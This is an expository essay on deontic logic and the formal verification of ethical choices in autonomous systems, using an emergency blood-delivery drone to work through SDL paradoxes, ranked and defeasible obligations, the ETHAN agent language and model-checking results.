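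Priya and Rao tested their logic on data from COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and from a loan approval system, but not on drones. For each system, they wrote five properties and used the solver Z3 to check them against recorded decisions. COMPAS met two of the five and the loan system met three. They describe this as bounded satisfiability checking, not an exhaustive search of a Kripke structure. The check covers the systems' recorded decisions, not their internal workings.

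Some of the formulas don't match their English descriptions. The requirement that the loan system give every applicant a decision has the form O(approved ∨ ¬approved). The loan system passes, but by necessitation so does any system, including one that never answers. For COMPAS, the rule against labelling people as reoffenders because of a sensitive attribute is ¬P(η → σ), where η is true of African-American defendants and σ of people whom the system labels as likely reoffenders. By the definition of P, this is O¬(η → σ). An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the formula amounts to O(η ∧ ¬σ), which requires every defendant to be African-American and not labelled a likely reoffender. COMPAS fails this requirement, but so would a perfectly fair system. A drone engineer who wrote "it is forbidden to cross if there is a crowd" as ¬P(crowd → cross)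 would likewise be requiring that there be a crowd.

### Landing or dropping the cargo

Even a correctly written obligation has strange consequences in SDL. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross gave his name to the simplest case. Suppose the blood drone ought to land:

1. landed → (landed ∨ dropped) is a tautology. If the drone has landed, it has landed or dropped its cargo.
2. Necessitation gives O(landed → (landed ∨ dropped)).
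3. K turns this into O(landed) → O(landed ∨ dropped).
4. O(landed) is true by assumption, so O(landed ∨ dropped) is true.

A drone that drops the blood on a roof and flies on satisfies the obligation in line 4 but still violates the original obligation to land. The derived obligation is therefore harmless as long as it stays with the original. It becomes dangerous if software passes only the derived obligation to a route planner, which may then select dropping the cargo as the easier way to satisfy it.

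The derivation relies on the SDL rule that if p implies q, then Op implies Oq. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the Good Samaritan paradox under the same rule. Suppose the drone ought to call an ambulance for the pedestrian it has hit. Calling an ambulance for a pedestrian it has hit implies that it has hit one, so by the rule, the drone ought to have hit a pedestrian.

If we gave up the rule, we would lose inferences we want, such as the one from "the drone ought to land and report its position" to "the drone ought to land". *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* proposes replacing the set of ideal worlds with a preference relation, on the principle that whatever is better than something permitted is itself permitted. It follows that whatever is worse than something forbidden is forbidden. In Ross's case, O(landed) forbids staying in the air. To derive O(landed ∨ dropped),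 we would have to show that staying in the air with the cargo on board is also forbidden. But that is arguably better than just staying in the air, which includes the possibility that the cargo has been dropped on someone, so the principle does not forbid it. This approach requires someone to specify which outcomes are better than others, and the paper leaves open what kind of preference relation would work best.

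### A patient beyond the no-fly zone

Suppose the drone's rulebook requires it to reach a patient, and the only route goes through a no-fly zone that the same rulebook tells it never to enter:

1. O(reach), from the medical rule.
2. O(reach → enter), because every history in which the drone reaches the patient is one in which it enters the zone.
3. O(enter), from 1 and 2 by K.
4. O(¬enter), from the no-fly rule.
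5. O(enter) ∧ O(¬enter), which contradicts axiom D.

Semantically, every ideal history would have to contain both the entry and its absence. No such history exists, but D requires at least one ideal history. Ordinary logic lets us prove anything from a contradiction, so a theorem prover could prove that the drone has landed safely whether or not it has.

Some philosophers reject D because they think genuine moral dilemmas exist. But even without D, O(enter) and O(¬enter) combine to give O(enter ∧ ¬enter). A contradiction implies every formula r, so O(r) is true for every r, and the drone is obliged to do everything, including land in the park. An engineer is better off keeping D and treating the contradiction as a warning that the rulebook doesn't settle what the drone should do on this flight. Fisher and colleagues describe a failing drone that has to breach a geofence to avoid crashing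 among people. Its rulebook needs to let one of the two obligations override the other.

### A duty that begins with a violation

Rules about what to do after a violation cause a different problem, which the philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised in 1963. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* illustrates it with a promise to help a friend. You ought to keep the promise, and if you don't, you ought to apologise. The obligation to apologise is called contrary-to-duty because it applies only when someone has failed in another duty. A drone's rulebook needs many obligations of this kind, since in an emergency some rule has often already been broken.

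Let c mean that the drone crosses a crowd and w that it sounds a warning. The warning frightens people, so the drone shouldn't sound it without a reason. The rulebook and the facts are as follows:

1. O¬c. The drone ought not to cross the crowd.
2. O(¬c → ¬w). It ought to be that if it doesn't cross, it gives no warning.
3. c → Ow. If it does cross, it ought to warn.
4. c. It crosses.

O¬w follows from 1 and 2 by K, and Ow follows from 3 and 4 by ordinary logic. These two results together contradict D, although the four English sentences are plainly consistent. The rulebook has no gap here, unlike in the no-fly case, and anyone who read it would know what the drone should do.

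We could rewrite the third line as O(c → w), to match the second. This removes the contradiction, but the new line is redundant. It already follows from O¬c, because c → w is true wherever c is false. O(c → ¬w) follows for the same reason, so the logic would equally support "if you cross, stay silent". Rewriting the second line as ¬c → O¬w would also make it redundant, since that formula follows from the fact that the drone crosses.

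Giving up axiom D doesn't help either. Everything becomes obligatory, and O¬c and Ow still imply O(¬c ∧ w), meaning that the drone ought to stay away from the crowd and warn it anyway. Philosophers call this the pragmatic oddity.

### Ranking the possibilities

SDL divides worlds into ideal ones and all the rest, so it cannot tell a bad outcome from a worse one. Dyadic deontic logic replaces the division with a ranking. Its operator has two places: O(q | p), "q is obligatory given p", is true when q is true in all the best worlds where p is true. For the crowd, a sensible ranking from best to worst is:

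1. The drone stays away and is silent.
2. It stays away but sounds a needless warning.
3. It crosses and warns.
4. It crosses in silence.

The first world is the best overall, so the drone ought not to cross. It is also the best world in which the drone stays away, so given ¬c the drone ought to be silent. The third is the best world in which the drone crosses, so given c it ought to warn. All three obligations hold even if the drone crosses, and none follows from the others. Dennis and colleagues likewise use ranked ethical policies to compare bad outcomes with worse ones.

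However, we can no longer derive a plain obligation directly from a conditional obligation and a fact. O(w | c) and c are both true, but Ow, which in this logic means "w is obligatory given nothing in particular", is false. The drone's software must still determine whether to sound the alarm, so the designers must add a rule for when a condition counts as given. Dyadic logics also have their own contrary-to-duty paradoxes, some of which van der Torre and Tan analyse.

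One answer is that a conditional obligation applies when its condition is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Judith Decew, who argues that the condition must also be settled. If on Monday you can still keep a promise due on Friday, you ought to keep it rather than prepare an apology, even if you are going to break it. The logicians Carmo and Jones treat the agent's own decisions as part of what is fixed. This is awkward for a program with explicit intentions, because an agent should not be able to shed a duty by deciding to break it. A BDI drone that has chosen a route over the crowd would have an actual obligation to warn but only an "ideal" obligation to stay away, even though it could still turn.

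Adding time is a cleaner way to avoid the contradiction. Suppose the crossing happens at time 1 and the warning is due at time 2. In Priya and Rao's semantics, we can count only histories with no crossing and no warning as ideal at time 0. At time 1, if the drone is crossing, we count the histories in which it warns at time 2 as ideal. At time 0 it ought to be that the drone doesn't warn at time 2, and at time 1 it ought to be that it does. These obligations are consistent because D forbids conflicting obligations only at a single moment. The third rule must be G(c → OXw), so that the duty starts when the crossing does. If the future crossing already created the duty at time 0, the contradiction would return.

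This doesn't help with rules in which the violation and the remedy occur at the same time. For example, a drone ought not to carry hazardous material, but if it does, it ought to bear a hazard label. There is no earlier moment when only the first duty applies, so these rules still need a ranking or something like it.

### Exceptions and second-best duties

Defeasible deontic logic stays closer to the way lawyers write rules. In the version that Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, use, a defeasible rule supports its conclusion unless a stronger rule supports the opposite. For the patient beyond the no-fly zone, we could write:

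- r1: zone ⇒ O(¬enter)
- r2: zone, patient_dying ⇒ O(enter)
- r2 > r1

On an ordinary flight, only r1 applies, and the drone has to stay out. When a patient is dying, both rules apply, but r2 overrides r1, so the only conclusion is O(enter). Without the priority, neither conclusion would follow in a standard defeasible logic, which at least keeps the conflict from affecting other conclusions.

A second device, the operator ⊗, covers violations by listing duties in order of preference. The rule crowd ⇒ O(¬cross ⊗ warn) means that when there is a crowd, the drone must not cross, and if it does, it must warn. The duty to warn takes effect only when the facts show that the drone is crossing. This one rule expresses the contrary-to-duty part of Chisholm's case.

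An engineer has to choose the right device for each case. A priority means that the weaker duty never applied, so a drone that enters the zone for a dying patient has done nothing wrong. With ⊗, the drone has broken a rule and must make up for it. An accident investigator would want to know whether the drone broke a rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Daniel Bonevac's earlier defeasible treatment of the paradox for blurring this distinction. In his logic, breaking the promise cancels the duty not to apologise, although the person who apologises has violated that duty.

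In a defeasible logic, a new rule with a high priority can cancel an obligation that engineers have already verified, so they must repeat the check whenever the rulebook changes. Standard deontic logic (SDL) avoids this problem because adding a premise never removes an earlier conclusion. The priorities in a defeasible logic are also ethical judgements that someone has to make and defend.

### What the drone itself ought to do

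O marks what ought to be the case but does not specify who must bring it about. "It ought to be that the crowd is warned" could describe a duty of the drone, its operator or the police. Logics of agency add a modal operator for "the agent sees to it that", usually shortened to stit. Their models are trees of moments, and an agent's action at a moment selects some of the histories, or paths through the tree, that pass through that moment. The agent sees to it that p when p is true in every history its action leaves open.

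John Horty's dominance act utilitarianism derives obligations from the values of these histories. One action dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the rest of the world does, and does better in at least one case. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it. The agent ought to see to it that p when every optimal action guarantees p.

Suppose the blood drone's battery might still get it to the hospital, but only if there is no headwind. The designers give each outcome a value:

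| Action | Calm | Headwind |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on to the hospital | 10 | −100 |
| Land in the empty field | 5 | 5 |
| Land in the park | −50 | −50 |

Landing in the field dominates landing in the park, because it is better in both kinds of weather. Neither landing in the field nor carrying on dominates the other, so both are optimal. Since neither involves landing in the park, the drone ought to avoid the park. It is not obliged to land in the field, even though carrying on could end in a crash.

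Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, constrain learning agents with a probabilistic version, expected act utilitarianism, in which an action is optimal when no other action has a higher expected value. If the chance of a headwind is 10 per cent, the expected value of carrying on is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and the drone ought to land in the field. At 1 per cent, the expected value is 8.9, and the drone ought to carry on. The obligation switches at about 4.5 per cent, so an error in the weather forecast or in the value assigned to a crash can change what the drone ought to do.

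With a finite set of actions, at least one is always optimal, so the logic cannot produce conflicting obligations like those over the no-fly zone. The aims still conflict in the ordinary sense, but the designers have already resolved that conflict by choosing the numbers. Ross's paradox remains, because an action that guarantees that the drone lands also guarantees that it lands or drops its cargo. Logics of agency also have difficulty expressing duties that belong to nobody. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a car whose doors ought to be closed and whose warning light ought to come on if they aren't. We would have to treat the warning system as an agent with obligations, or deny that the sentence makes sense.

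Engineers might prefer a simpler approach, in which an action is forbidden when it leads to a state marked "violation". The computer scientist John-Jules Meyer built a logic on this idea in 1988, but Albert Anglberger later found a serious flaw. In Meyer's system, if an action is forbidden, every action that follows it is forbidden too. After a forbidden crossing, both warning and not warning would be forbidden, so both would be obligatory. If we add an axiom that rules out such conflicts, the logic implies that a forbidden crossing can never happen. More generally, it implies that no possible action is forbidden, so the logic is useless for describing violations.

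### Testing rival logics by machine

The consequences of a deontic logic are easy to miss on paper. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, present LogiKEy, a framework for testing these logics with existing theorem provers. Writing a new prover for each logic would take a lot of work, so they translate every logic into higher-order logic, a very expressive language that allows statements about properties and functions as well as objects.

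The translation treats a formula as a function that takes a state and returns true or false. The SDL operator O then needs only one line:

O = λp. λs. ∀t. (R s t → p t)

Given a formula p and a state s, this definition returns true if p is true at every state t that R links to s. To try a different logic, the user changes the definition and keeps the same tools.

A LogiKEy project has three layers: the logic, the ethical or legal rules written in it, and the application. If the application reveals a problem, the user can change the rules or the logic. For the crowd example, we would first enter the definition of SDL and the four sentences into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and try to derive a contradiction. Isabelle can pass the problem to several automatic provers, which should find the short proof given above. We would then replace O with a dyadic operator, rewrite the sentences and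 run Nitpick, a program that searches for models. A model with the four ranked worlds would show that the new rulebook is consistent. We could also check whether the new logic still allows the step from "land" to "land or drop the cargo".

Higher-order logic is undecidable, so no program can settle every question in it. If the provers find no contradiction in a set of rules after an hour, one may still exist, but finding a model that satisfies the rules proves them consistent. Benzmüller and colleagues report that undecidability is often not a problem in practice. Their case studies include contrary-to-duty reasoning about the European Union's data protection regulation and a moral theory by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. The tools show what follows from a set of rules, but users still have to decide whether they can accept the consequences.

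### Overridable rules in a robot's planner

Waldner and colleagues put defeasible deontic logic inside a working planner. Their simulated robot arm pushes a cube around a grid of nine cells. One rule forbids the cube from entering the centre cell, but a higher-priority rule permits entry when a coloured sign is green. To get a green sign, the arm must first push the cube to a yellow checkpoint. Another rule uses ⊗ to require the arm to keep the cube out of the centre and, if the cube is there anyway, to remove it. The set-up resembles a restricted airspace that a drone may enter after clearance.

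Before each push, the planner explores possible sequences of pushes. A world model, which is a neural network trained to predict what happens next, predicts the result of each push from a camera image. Smaller learned components called probes estimate the cube's position from that prediction, and the planner discards any push that would put the cube in a prohibited position. Because the planner enforces the rules during operation, the evidence that this works comes from test runs instead of a proof.

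In 400 runs, the planner that discarded illegal pushes kept the cube out of illegal cells 64.7 per cent of the time, 5.9 times as often as a planner that ignored the law. It completed 66.2 per cent of its tasks, while the one that ignored the law completed almost all of them. A third planner weighed a penalty for each violation against progress. It completed 95.8 per cent of its tasks but complied with the centre-cell rule in only 44.8 per cent of runs.

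The priority rule changed the robot's behaviour as intended. When the law-abiding planner could move the cube into the centre, it did so in 7.4 per cent of decisions while entry was forbidden and 53.5 per cent while the sign was green. However, the sign responded to the cube's true position in the simulator, not the robot's estimate of it.

Waldner and colleagues also changed the law in the middle of a run. They added a rule that sent the cube back to its starting cell and cancelled any green sign. In 152 of the 400 runs, the cube was in the centre when the rule was added, and in 112 of those the robot had permission to be there until that moment. The ⊗ rule got the cube out by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs. A drone would face the same problem if the authorities closed an airspace while it was inside.

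Perception errors caused most of the failures. When the planner received the cube's true position, it obeyed the law in 93 per cent of runs. When it used the camera, the duty to leave the centre took effect 129 times, but in 68 of these the cube wasn't there, so the robot had to make up for a violation it had not committed. Adding a 4-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised compliance from 64.7 to 88.7 per cent.

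The measured compliance also depended on what "in the centre cell" meant, even though the logical formula stayed the same. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs for the centre-cell rule alone. The law-abiding planner obeyed the rule in 65.5 per cent of runs if no part of the cube could enter the cell at any point along its path, and in 97.8 per cent if only the position of the cube's midpoint at rest counted.

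## Proving that a drone picks the least bad available plan

Waldner and colleagues' planner discards any push that would break a rule. In an emergency, every plan a drone has may break a rule, and discarding them all would leave it with no plan. Dennis and colleagues designed ETHAN, a programming language for BDI agents, for this situation. An ETHAN agent compares its plans by how bad their violations would be and executes the least bad one.

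Dennis, Fisher and colleagues published a prototype in 2013 and a journal article, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, in 2016. In the article, they claim to show that the agent executes, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". This claim is limited by what the agent believes and which plans it has available, and the designers' ranking determines which plan counts as "most ethical".

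### Principles that an agent may break

Earlier work on military drones treated ethical rules as absolute limits. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is a separate module that intercepts any plan to use lethal force. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018), the governor gathers evidence about the situation, checks the plan against a list of prohibitions and obligations, and vetoes the plan if it breaks any of them. Otherwise, it looks for a combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is likely to hit the target with little collateral damage.

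A veto works for a weapon, which can usually hold its fire, but an aircraft running out of fuel has to come down somewhere. Dennis and colleagues therefore treat ethical principles as soft constraints, which the agent may violate when it has no better option. They also put the governor inside the agent, where it compares plans before the agent commits to one. All the principles always apply, unlike contrary-to-duty obligations, which take effect only after a violation.

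The prototype starts from four general principles. In decreasing order of importance, they are not to harm people, not to harm animals, not to damage the aircraft itself and not to damage property. What counts as breaking them depends on the situation. Moving ten metres to the left may hit someone when the aircraft is on the ground but is probably harmless in the air. For each phase of flight, such as taxiing or landing, the designers therefore list the specific outcomes that would break a principle and rank them. An entry has the form E(c, φ, i), where c is the phase, φ is the outcome and i is its rank. Rank 1 is the least serious. For the blood drone, a policy for emergency landings might be:

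- E(landing, hits_person, 4)
- E(landing, hits_animal, 3)
- E(landing, breaks_drone, 2)
- E(landing, damages_property, 1)

### When the normal plans run out

ETHAN extends an existing BDI language called Gwendolen. Dennis and colleagues assume that the plans in the agent's ordinary library are ethical and that engineers have already verified them against the Rules of the Air. The agent uses the policy only when no ordinary plan applies or when all the applicable ones have failed.

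To detect this, ETHAN records every plan the agent tries for a goal and doesn't let it repeat one. When no plans are left, the agent sends the goal and the list of relevant principles to an external planner, such as a route planner. The planner returns new plans, each tagged with the principles it might violate. The agent executes the least bad plan, and if that fails, it tries the next least bad.

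The agent compares the plans itself instead of sending the ranks to the planner. Dennis and colleagues considered letting the planner choose the best plan, but they wanted to be able to keep the policy private. Having the agent compare the plans also helps verification, because the model checker examines the agent's program.

The planner and its tags are outside that program. For the prototype, Dennis and colleagues wrote the plans and tags by hand for each scenario instead of building a planner. If a tag is missing, the agent will still compare the lists correctly, but one of them will be incomplete.

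### How the agent compares two plans

The agent compares two plans and prefers the one whose most serious violation has the lower rank. If those ranks are equal, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at that rank. If the counts are also equal, it compares the plans at the next rank down. Plans that match at every rank are equally ethical.

More formally, let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of violations that plans p₁ and p₂ risk. Then p₁ is more ethical than p₂ when at least one of these conditions holds:

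1. Some violation in S₂ has a higher rank than every violation in S₁.
2. At some rank i, S₁ contains fewer violations than S₂, and the two sets contain equal numbers at every rank above i.

The 2013 paper appears to misprint condition 1. The condition has S₂ in both places, so it requires a violation in S₂ that outranks every violation in S₂, including itself, which is impossible. With S₁ in the second place, the condition produces the choices that the paper reports. It also agrees with the summary in Dennis's (2023) slides, *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, that once violations common to both plans are set aside, the plan with the more serious worst violation is worse.

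Condition 2 also needed correcting. The paper's version requires "exactly one" violation in S₂ to match each violation in S₁ at the higher ranks. Suppose p₁ has two violations of rank 4, while p₂ has one of rank 4 and one of rank 3. Under that wording, p₁ is better because it has fewer violations at rank 3, and p₂ is better because it has fewer at rank 4. Requiring S₁ and S₂ to have equal numbers of violations at each higher rank removes this contradiction.

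The slides give a slightly different rule for breaking ties. When two plans' worst violations are equally bad, this rule uses the total number of violations in each plan, not just the number at that rank. A plan with two violations of rank 4 would beat a plan with one violation of rank 4 and two minor ones, but it would lose under the 2013 order because it has more grave violations. The two rules agree in all three published scenarios, but an engineer would need to know which one a program uses before trying to verify it.

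### Three emergencies

The table lists the plans in each scenario and the ranks of the principles they may violate.

| Emergency | Plan | Ranks violated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | Turn left off the runway | 2, 1 | Chosen |
| Brake failure | Turn right off the runway | 3, 1 | Rejected |
| Brake failure | Continue straight on | 4 | Rejected |
| Erratic intruder | Turn left | 2 | Tried first, fails |
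| Erratic intruder | Return to base | 4 | Tried next, works |
| Erratic intruder | Make an emergency landing | 4, 3, 2 | Not needed |
| Low fuel | Land on an empty public road | 4, 2 | Chosen |
| Low fuel | Land in a field under power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 | Rejected |
| Low fuel | Land in a field with people | 5, 2 | Rejected |

In one scenario, the drone's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a member of staff has strayed onto the ground on the right. The possible violations, from least to most serious, are damage to the drone (rank 1), damage to airport hardware (rank 2), a collision with people (rank 3) and a collision with a crewed aircraft (rank 4). The agent turns the drone left, risking damage to the lights and the drone. Going straight on would violate only one principle, so an agent that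 only counted violations would have steered the drone towards the crewed aircraft.

The tags for turning right include the person and the drone but leave out the lights on that side. This doesn't affect the choice here, but a proof about the agent's choices would not reveal such an omission.

The erratic intruder is an aircraft that approaches head-on and doesn't take the expected evasive action. When the drone's sensor reports it, the agent changes its flight phase from "cruise" to "emergency avoid" and adopts the goal of avoiding a collision. Its only ordinary plan for this goal is to request a route to the right, follow it and wait. If the sensor stops reporting the intruder, the agent has achieved its goal.

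In the scenario, the intruder is still approaching, so the agent calls the planner. Breaking the turn-right rule or the 500-foot rule has rank 2, hitting something on the ground has rank 3, and hitting another aircraft has rank 4. Turning left breaks only the turn-right rule, so the agent tries that first. When the intruder matches this turn too, two plans remain, and both risk hitting an aircraft. The agent returns to base because an emergency landing would add two more violations.

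When fuel is low and the drone can't find a safe landing site, it has to choose between a road, a field with people in it, and a field under power lines. Hitting people is the most serious outcome, at rank 5, so the drone rules out the field with people in it. The other two sites both risk damage to critical infrastructure, at rank 4. The field under power lines also risks a collision with objects on the ground, at rank 3, so the drone lands on the road.

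### What the model checker examines

Agent JPF (AJPF) is the model checker that Webster and colleagues used for the Rules of the Air. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) explains how it is built. AJPF is based on Java PathFinder, a modified version of the software that runs Java programs, which explores every possible execution instead of just one. An interpreter for the agent's language, also written in Java, runs on top of it. If the environment is written in Java too, AJPF can check the agent and its environment together.

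AJPF's formulas combine LTL with operators that refer to the agent's data. B p means that the agent believes p, whether or not p is true. AJPF evaluates B p using the agent's stored beliefs and the rules for deriving more. This is simpler than defining belief with an accessibility relation, which would require checking p in every state the agent considers possible.

AJPF had no operator for ethics, so Dennis and colleagues made the agent store extra beliefs about which plans apply, which ones it has tried and which principles each plan violates. When the agent selects a plan that violates a principle φ, it stores the belief concern(φ). The agent can also derive others_violate(L) from these records, which means every untried plan violates at least one principle in the list L.

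In the intruder scenario, let φ₁ be the turn-right rule, φ₂ the 500-foot rule, φ₃ the principle against hitting objects on the ground and φ₄ the principle against hitting aircraft. Dennis and colleagues proved four formulas:

- G(B concern(φ₁) → B others_violate([φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))
- G(B concern(φ₂) → B others_violate([φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))
- G(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))
- G(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

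In words, whenever the agent believes that its chosen plan violates a principle, it also believes that every untried plan violates one at least as serious. (The formula for φ₂ is slightly stricter, because it omits φ₁, which has the same rank.) For example, when the drone returns to base, it risks hitting an aircraft, so the last formula requires every untried plan to carry that risk too. The only untried plan at that point is the emergency landing, which also risks hitting an aircraft.

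The search covered only the intruder scenario. The plans and their tags were fixed, but the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so each plan could succeed or fail. AJPF explored 54 states for each formula and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer with 4 gigabytes of memory.

### How much the four formulas prove

The formulas test only the most serious violation of each plan and leave out the tie-breaking rule. Suppose that, after the left turn fails, a faulty agent makes an emergency landing instead of returning to base. All four formulas would still be true, because returning to base violates φ₄, which is in every list. Equivalent formulas for the low-fuel scenario would also be true of an agent that landed under the power lines instead of on the road. Dennis and colleagues write that "further similar properties" can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical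 plan, but those properties would have to compare the plans rank by rank.

The scenario also makes two of the formulas easy to satisfy. The emergency landing is the only plan that violates φ₂ or φ₃, and it comes last in the order. By the time the agent selects it, no other untried plans remain, so a claim about all other untried plans is trivially true.

Dennis describes a wider search that would test the comparison better. The plans have no fixed content, and the model checker tries every combination of violations. With three plans and four principles, there are 4,096 combinations, since each plan can violate any of 16 sets of principles. If the agent picks the least bad plan in all of them, the result doesn't depend on how someone tagged the plans in one scenario.

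Such searches can be slow. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) reports that verifying four properties in the 2016 article took four days. The 2013 prototype's formulas took about a minute and a half altogether. These were different runs, so the two figures don't give a growth rate, but they suggest that the 2013 times were short largely because the scenario was small. Dennis and colleagues called the 2013 work preliminary and left open how the approach scales. They also disliked adding beliefs purely for verification, because an agent's beliefs can affect what it does. They would have preferred a specification language that could refer to ethical choices directly.

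### A proof with the ranks reversed

The 2013 paper's code for the brake-failure scenario doesn't match its text. The code gives damage to the drone rank 4, airport hardware rank 3, people rank 2 and crewed aircraft rank 1, but a higher number means a more serious violation under the paper's convention. The worst violation would be rank 4 for turning left or right and only rank 1 for going straight on, so an agent that ran this policy would go straight into the crewed aircraft.

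This applies to the printed listing but not necessarily to the program that Dennis and colleagues ran, since they abridged the code for publication and report that the agent turned left. No single ranking convention makes both this listing and the one for the intruder scenario produce the reported behaviour. Treating rank 1 as the most serious would explain the left turn here, but the intruder listing has the ranks in the same order as the text, so under that convention the agent would have returned to base before trying a left turn. The reversed ranks don't affect the published proof, which is for the intruder scenario.

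A drone with the reversed policy would still pass verification. Going straight on violates only the principle about crewed aircraft, which this policy ranks as the least serious of the four, so the list of principles that are at least as serious contains all four. Turning left and turning right each violate two principles on the list. The formula is therefore true, and the engineers have a valid proof that the drone follows its policy, even though it flies toward the crewed aircraft.

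The proof succeeds because the list in the formula comes from the same faulty ranking as the program. If an engineer wrote the list from the intended ranking, it would contain only the principle about crewed aircraft. Turning left doesn't violate that principle, so the formula would be false, and AJPF would return a counterexample. Copying the ranks from the program into the specification saves time but prevents AJPF from detecting this kind of error.

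Nallur similarly notes that a typing error could reverse the priorities of a robot that scores the predicted outcomes of its actions, even if the code remains valid.

### Checking the landing choice directly

Another safeguard is to specify what the drone should do in a particular situation, without mentioning ranks, and check that it does so. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) distinguish such checks from proofs that a program implements its policy correctly, and argue that both are needed even when stakeholders have approved the policy.

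In the example, a drone making an emergency landing has four possible landing sites: a field under power lines, a field with people in it, an empty public road and an empty field. Each plan has fixed consequences, but the available plans vary. AJPF checked the agent's choice for all 16 combinations of available plans, including the one with no plans. The check showed that the drone lands on the road only if the empty field isn't available.

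For the brake failure, the corresponding requirement would be that the drone goes straight on only if it can't turn left or right. The reversed policy would fail this check. But an engineer has to think of each requirement first, and each one covers only the situation it describes.

The 2024 version uses the four general principles. Landing on the road and landing in the field under power lines both violate only the one about property, so the policy treats them as equally ethical and leaves the choice between them open. The more detailed ranking from 2013 prefers the road. A check that the drone never lands under power lines when a road is available could reveal this difference, but a check about the empty field could not.

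### Probability and the number of people

Even if the program is correct and the ranks are as intended, the order can lead the drone to choose a plan that few people would defend, because the order depends only on whether a plan might violate a principle. Dennis and colleagues state that they do not consider the degree of a violation.

Suppose the blood drone has to land on either a footpath or a car park. On the footpath, it has a 1 in 2 chance of hitting someone. In the car park, the chance is 1 in 10,000, but it will almost certainly dent a car. A planner that tags every possible violation labels both plans "hits person" and only the car park plan "damages property". The plans tie on the most serious violation, so the planner compares them on property damage and chooses the footpath, where the drone is 5,000 times as likely to hit someone.

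The designers could set the planner to ignore small risks. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the car park would lose its "hits person" tag and the drone would land there. But choosing the threshold is an ethical judgement, and it would be built into the planner, outside the verified program. The agent would also still treat a risk of 1 in 900 the same as a risk of 1 in 2.

The agent also ignores how many people a plan would harm. It counts violated principles, so hitting one person and hitting 20 people each count as one violation of rank 4. If the alternatives are a crowded park and a lane with one pedestrian and a garden fence, the drone chooses the park, because damaging the fence would add a second violation.

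Ranks still have advantages over expected value, which requires a probability and a numerical weight for every harm. A small error in either can change the choice, as in the earlier headwind example. Dennis and Fisher also warn that numerical optimisation makes a system harder to understand and verify. People can read a ranked list and object to it. Dennis and Fisher concede in the same paper that, without an agreed moral framework, reasoning of this kind can at best choose correctly most of the time.

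### Predicting outcomes

The consequence engine, a related design, gets its ethical information from simulation instead of a planner's tags. Alan Winfield and colleagues built it for small wheeled robots, some of which played the part of humans heading for a hole. The robot simulates each action it could take, predicts what would happen to everyone involved and filters out the worse options. It can choose to block a human's path to keep them out of the hole. The robot saved the human in every run with only one. When there were two, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

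In their 2015 study, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine so that AJPF could check it. Their version first keeps the actions that are best for humans and then, among those, the ones best for the robot. It adds up the severity of the outcomes for all humans, so two people in the hole count as worse than one, at least when the simulation predicts the number correctly. But because humans take strict priority, the engine can't choose an action that does minor harm to a human to prevent the destruction of the robot.

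The verification covered the engine on its own, with four abstract actions that could each have any combination of four bad outcomes, giving 65,536 cases. In all of them, if the engine selected an action that would leave a human in the hole, every other action would do so too.

The researchers also put a robot with this engine on a grid of 25 squares, with a hole in the middle and two humans who might walk towards it. They used AJPF to prove that the robot always reaches its target, but not that the humans stay safe. To measure the risk, they exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. One human never fell into the hole, but the other had a 71.9 per cent probability of falling in.

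Both results are correct. The robot first moved to a far corner because that was the safe square closest to its target. At that point, it had not detected danger to either human. When one of them later approached the hole, the hole was in the robot's way. The engine had chosen among the actions available at each step, but it looked only one action ahead, so it could not predict that an early move would leave it without a good option later. ETHAN also compares only the plans currently available, so a proof that it chooses the least bad one doesn't rule out that the drone could have avoided the emergency.

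### What researchers have built since

Dennis and Fisher's 2018 paper proposes giving the agent better information through separate programs called evidential reasoners. Each would assess one concern, such as safety or privacy, and pass its findings to an ethical arbiter that makes the choice. The findings could include how severe and how certain a harm is, and who and how many people it affects. The arbiter could then distinguish the footpath from the car park, but someone would still have to decide how it should weigh a small risk to many people against a large risk to one. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that the architecture doesn't solve these problems. Cardoso and colleagues implemented a framework of this kind in 2021.

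In her 2023 slides, Dennis still lists reasoning about risk and uncertainty as something to explore. She also mentions a 2023 method by Kolker and colleagues that combines several ethical principles and accounts for uncertainty. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) instead models ethical decisions based on risk as Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places to show a process's progress, and uses these models for both verification and validation.

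ETHAN is also limited because its designers must know every context in advance, and the drone can be in only one at a time. If two contexts overlap, one policy might rank φ₂ above φ₁ and the other φ₃ above φ₁, which leaves the agent with no way to compare φ₂ with φ₃. Nallur rightly criticises the assumption of a single foreseen context, since the context of a real flight can change in ways nobody planned for. His claim that the method assumes only one applicable plan is mistaken, because ETHAN is designed to choose between several.

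A later system, Juno, lets the policy change with the context. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis describes Juno's context rules as pairs of a condition and an update. When the condition becomes true, the system applies the update to its ethical rules before reasoning about what to do. A drone could use such a rule to change its ranking when it leaves farmland and enters a city. The designers would still have to supply the condition and the update.

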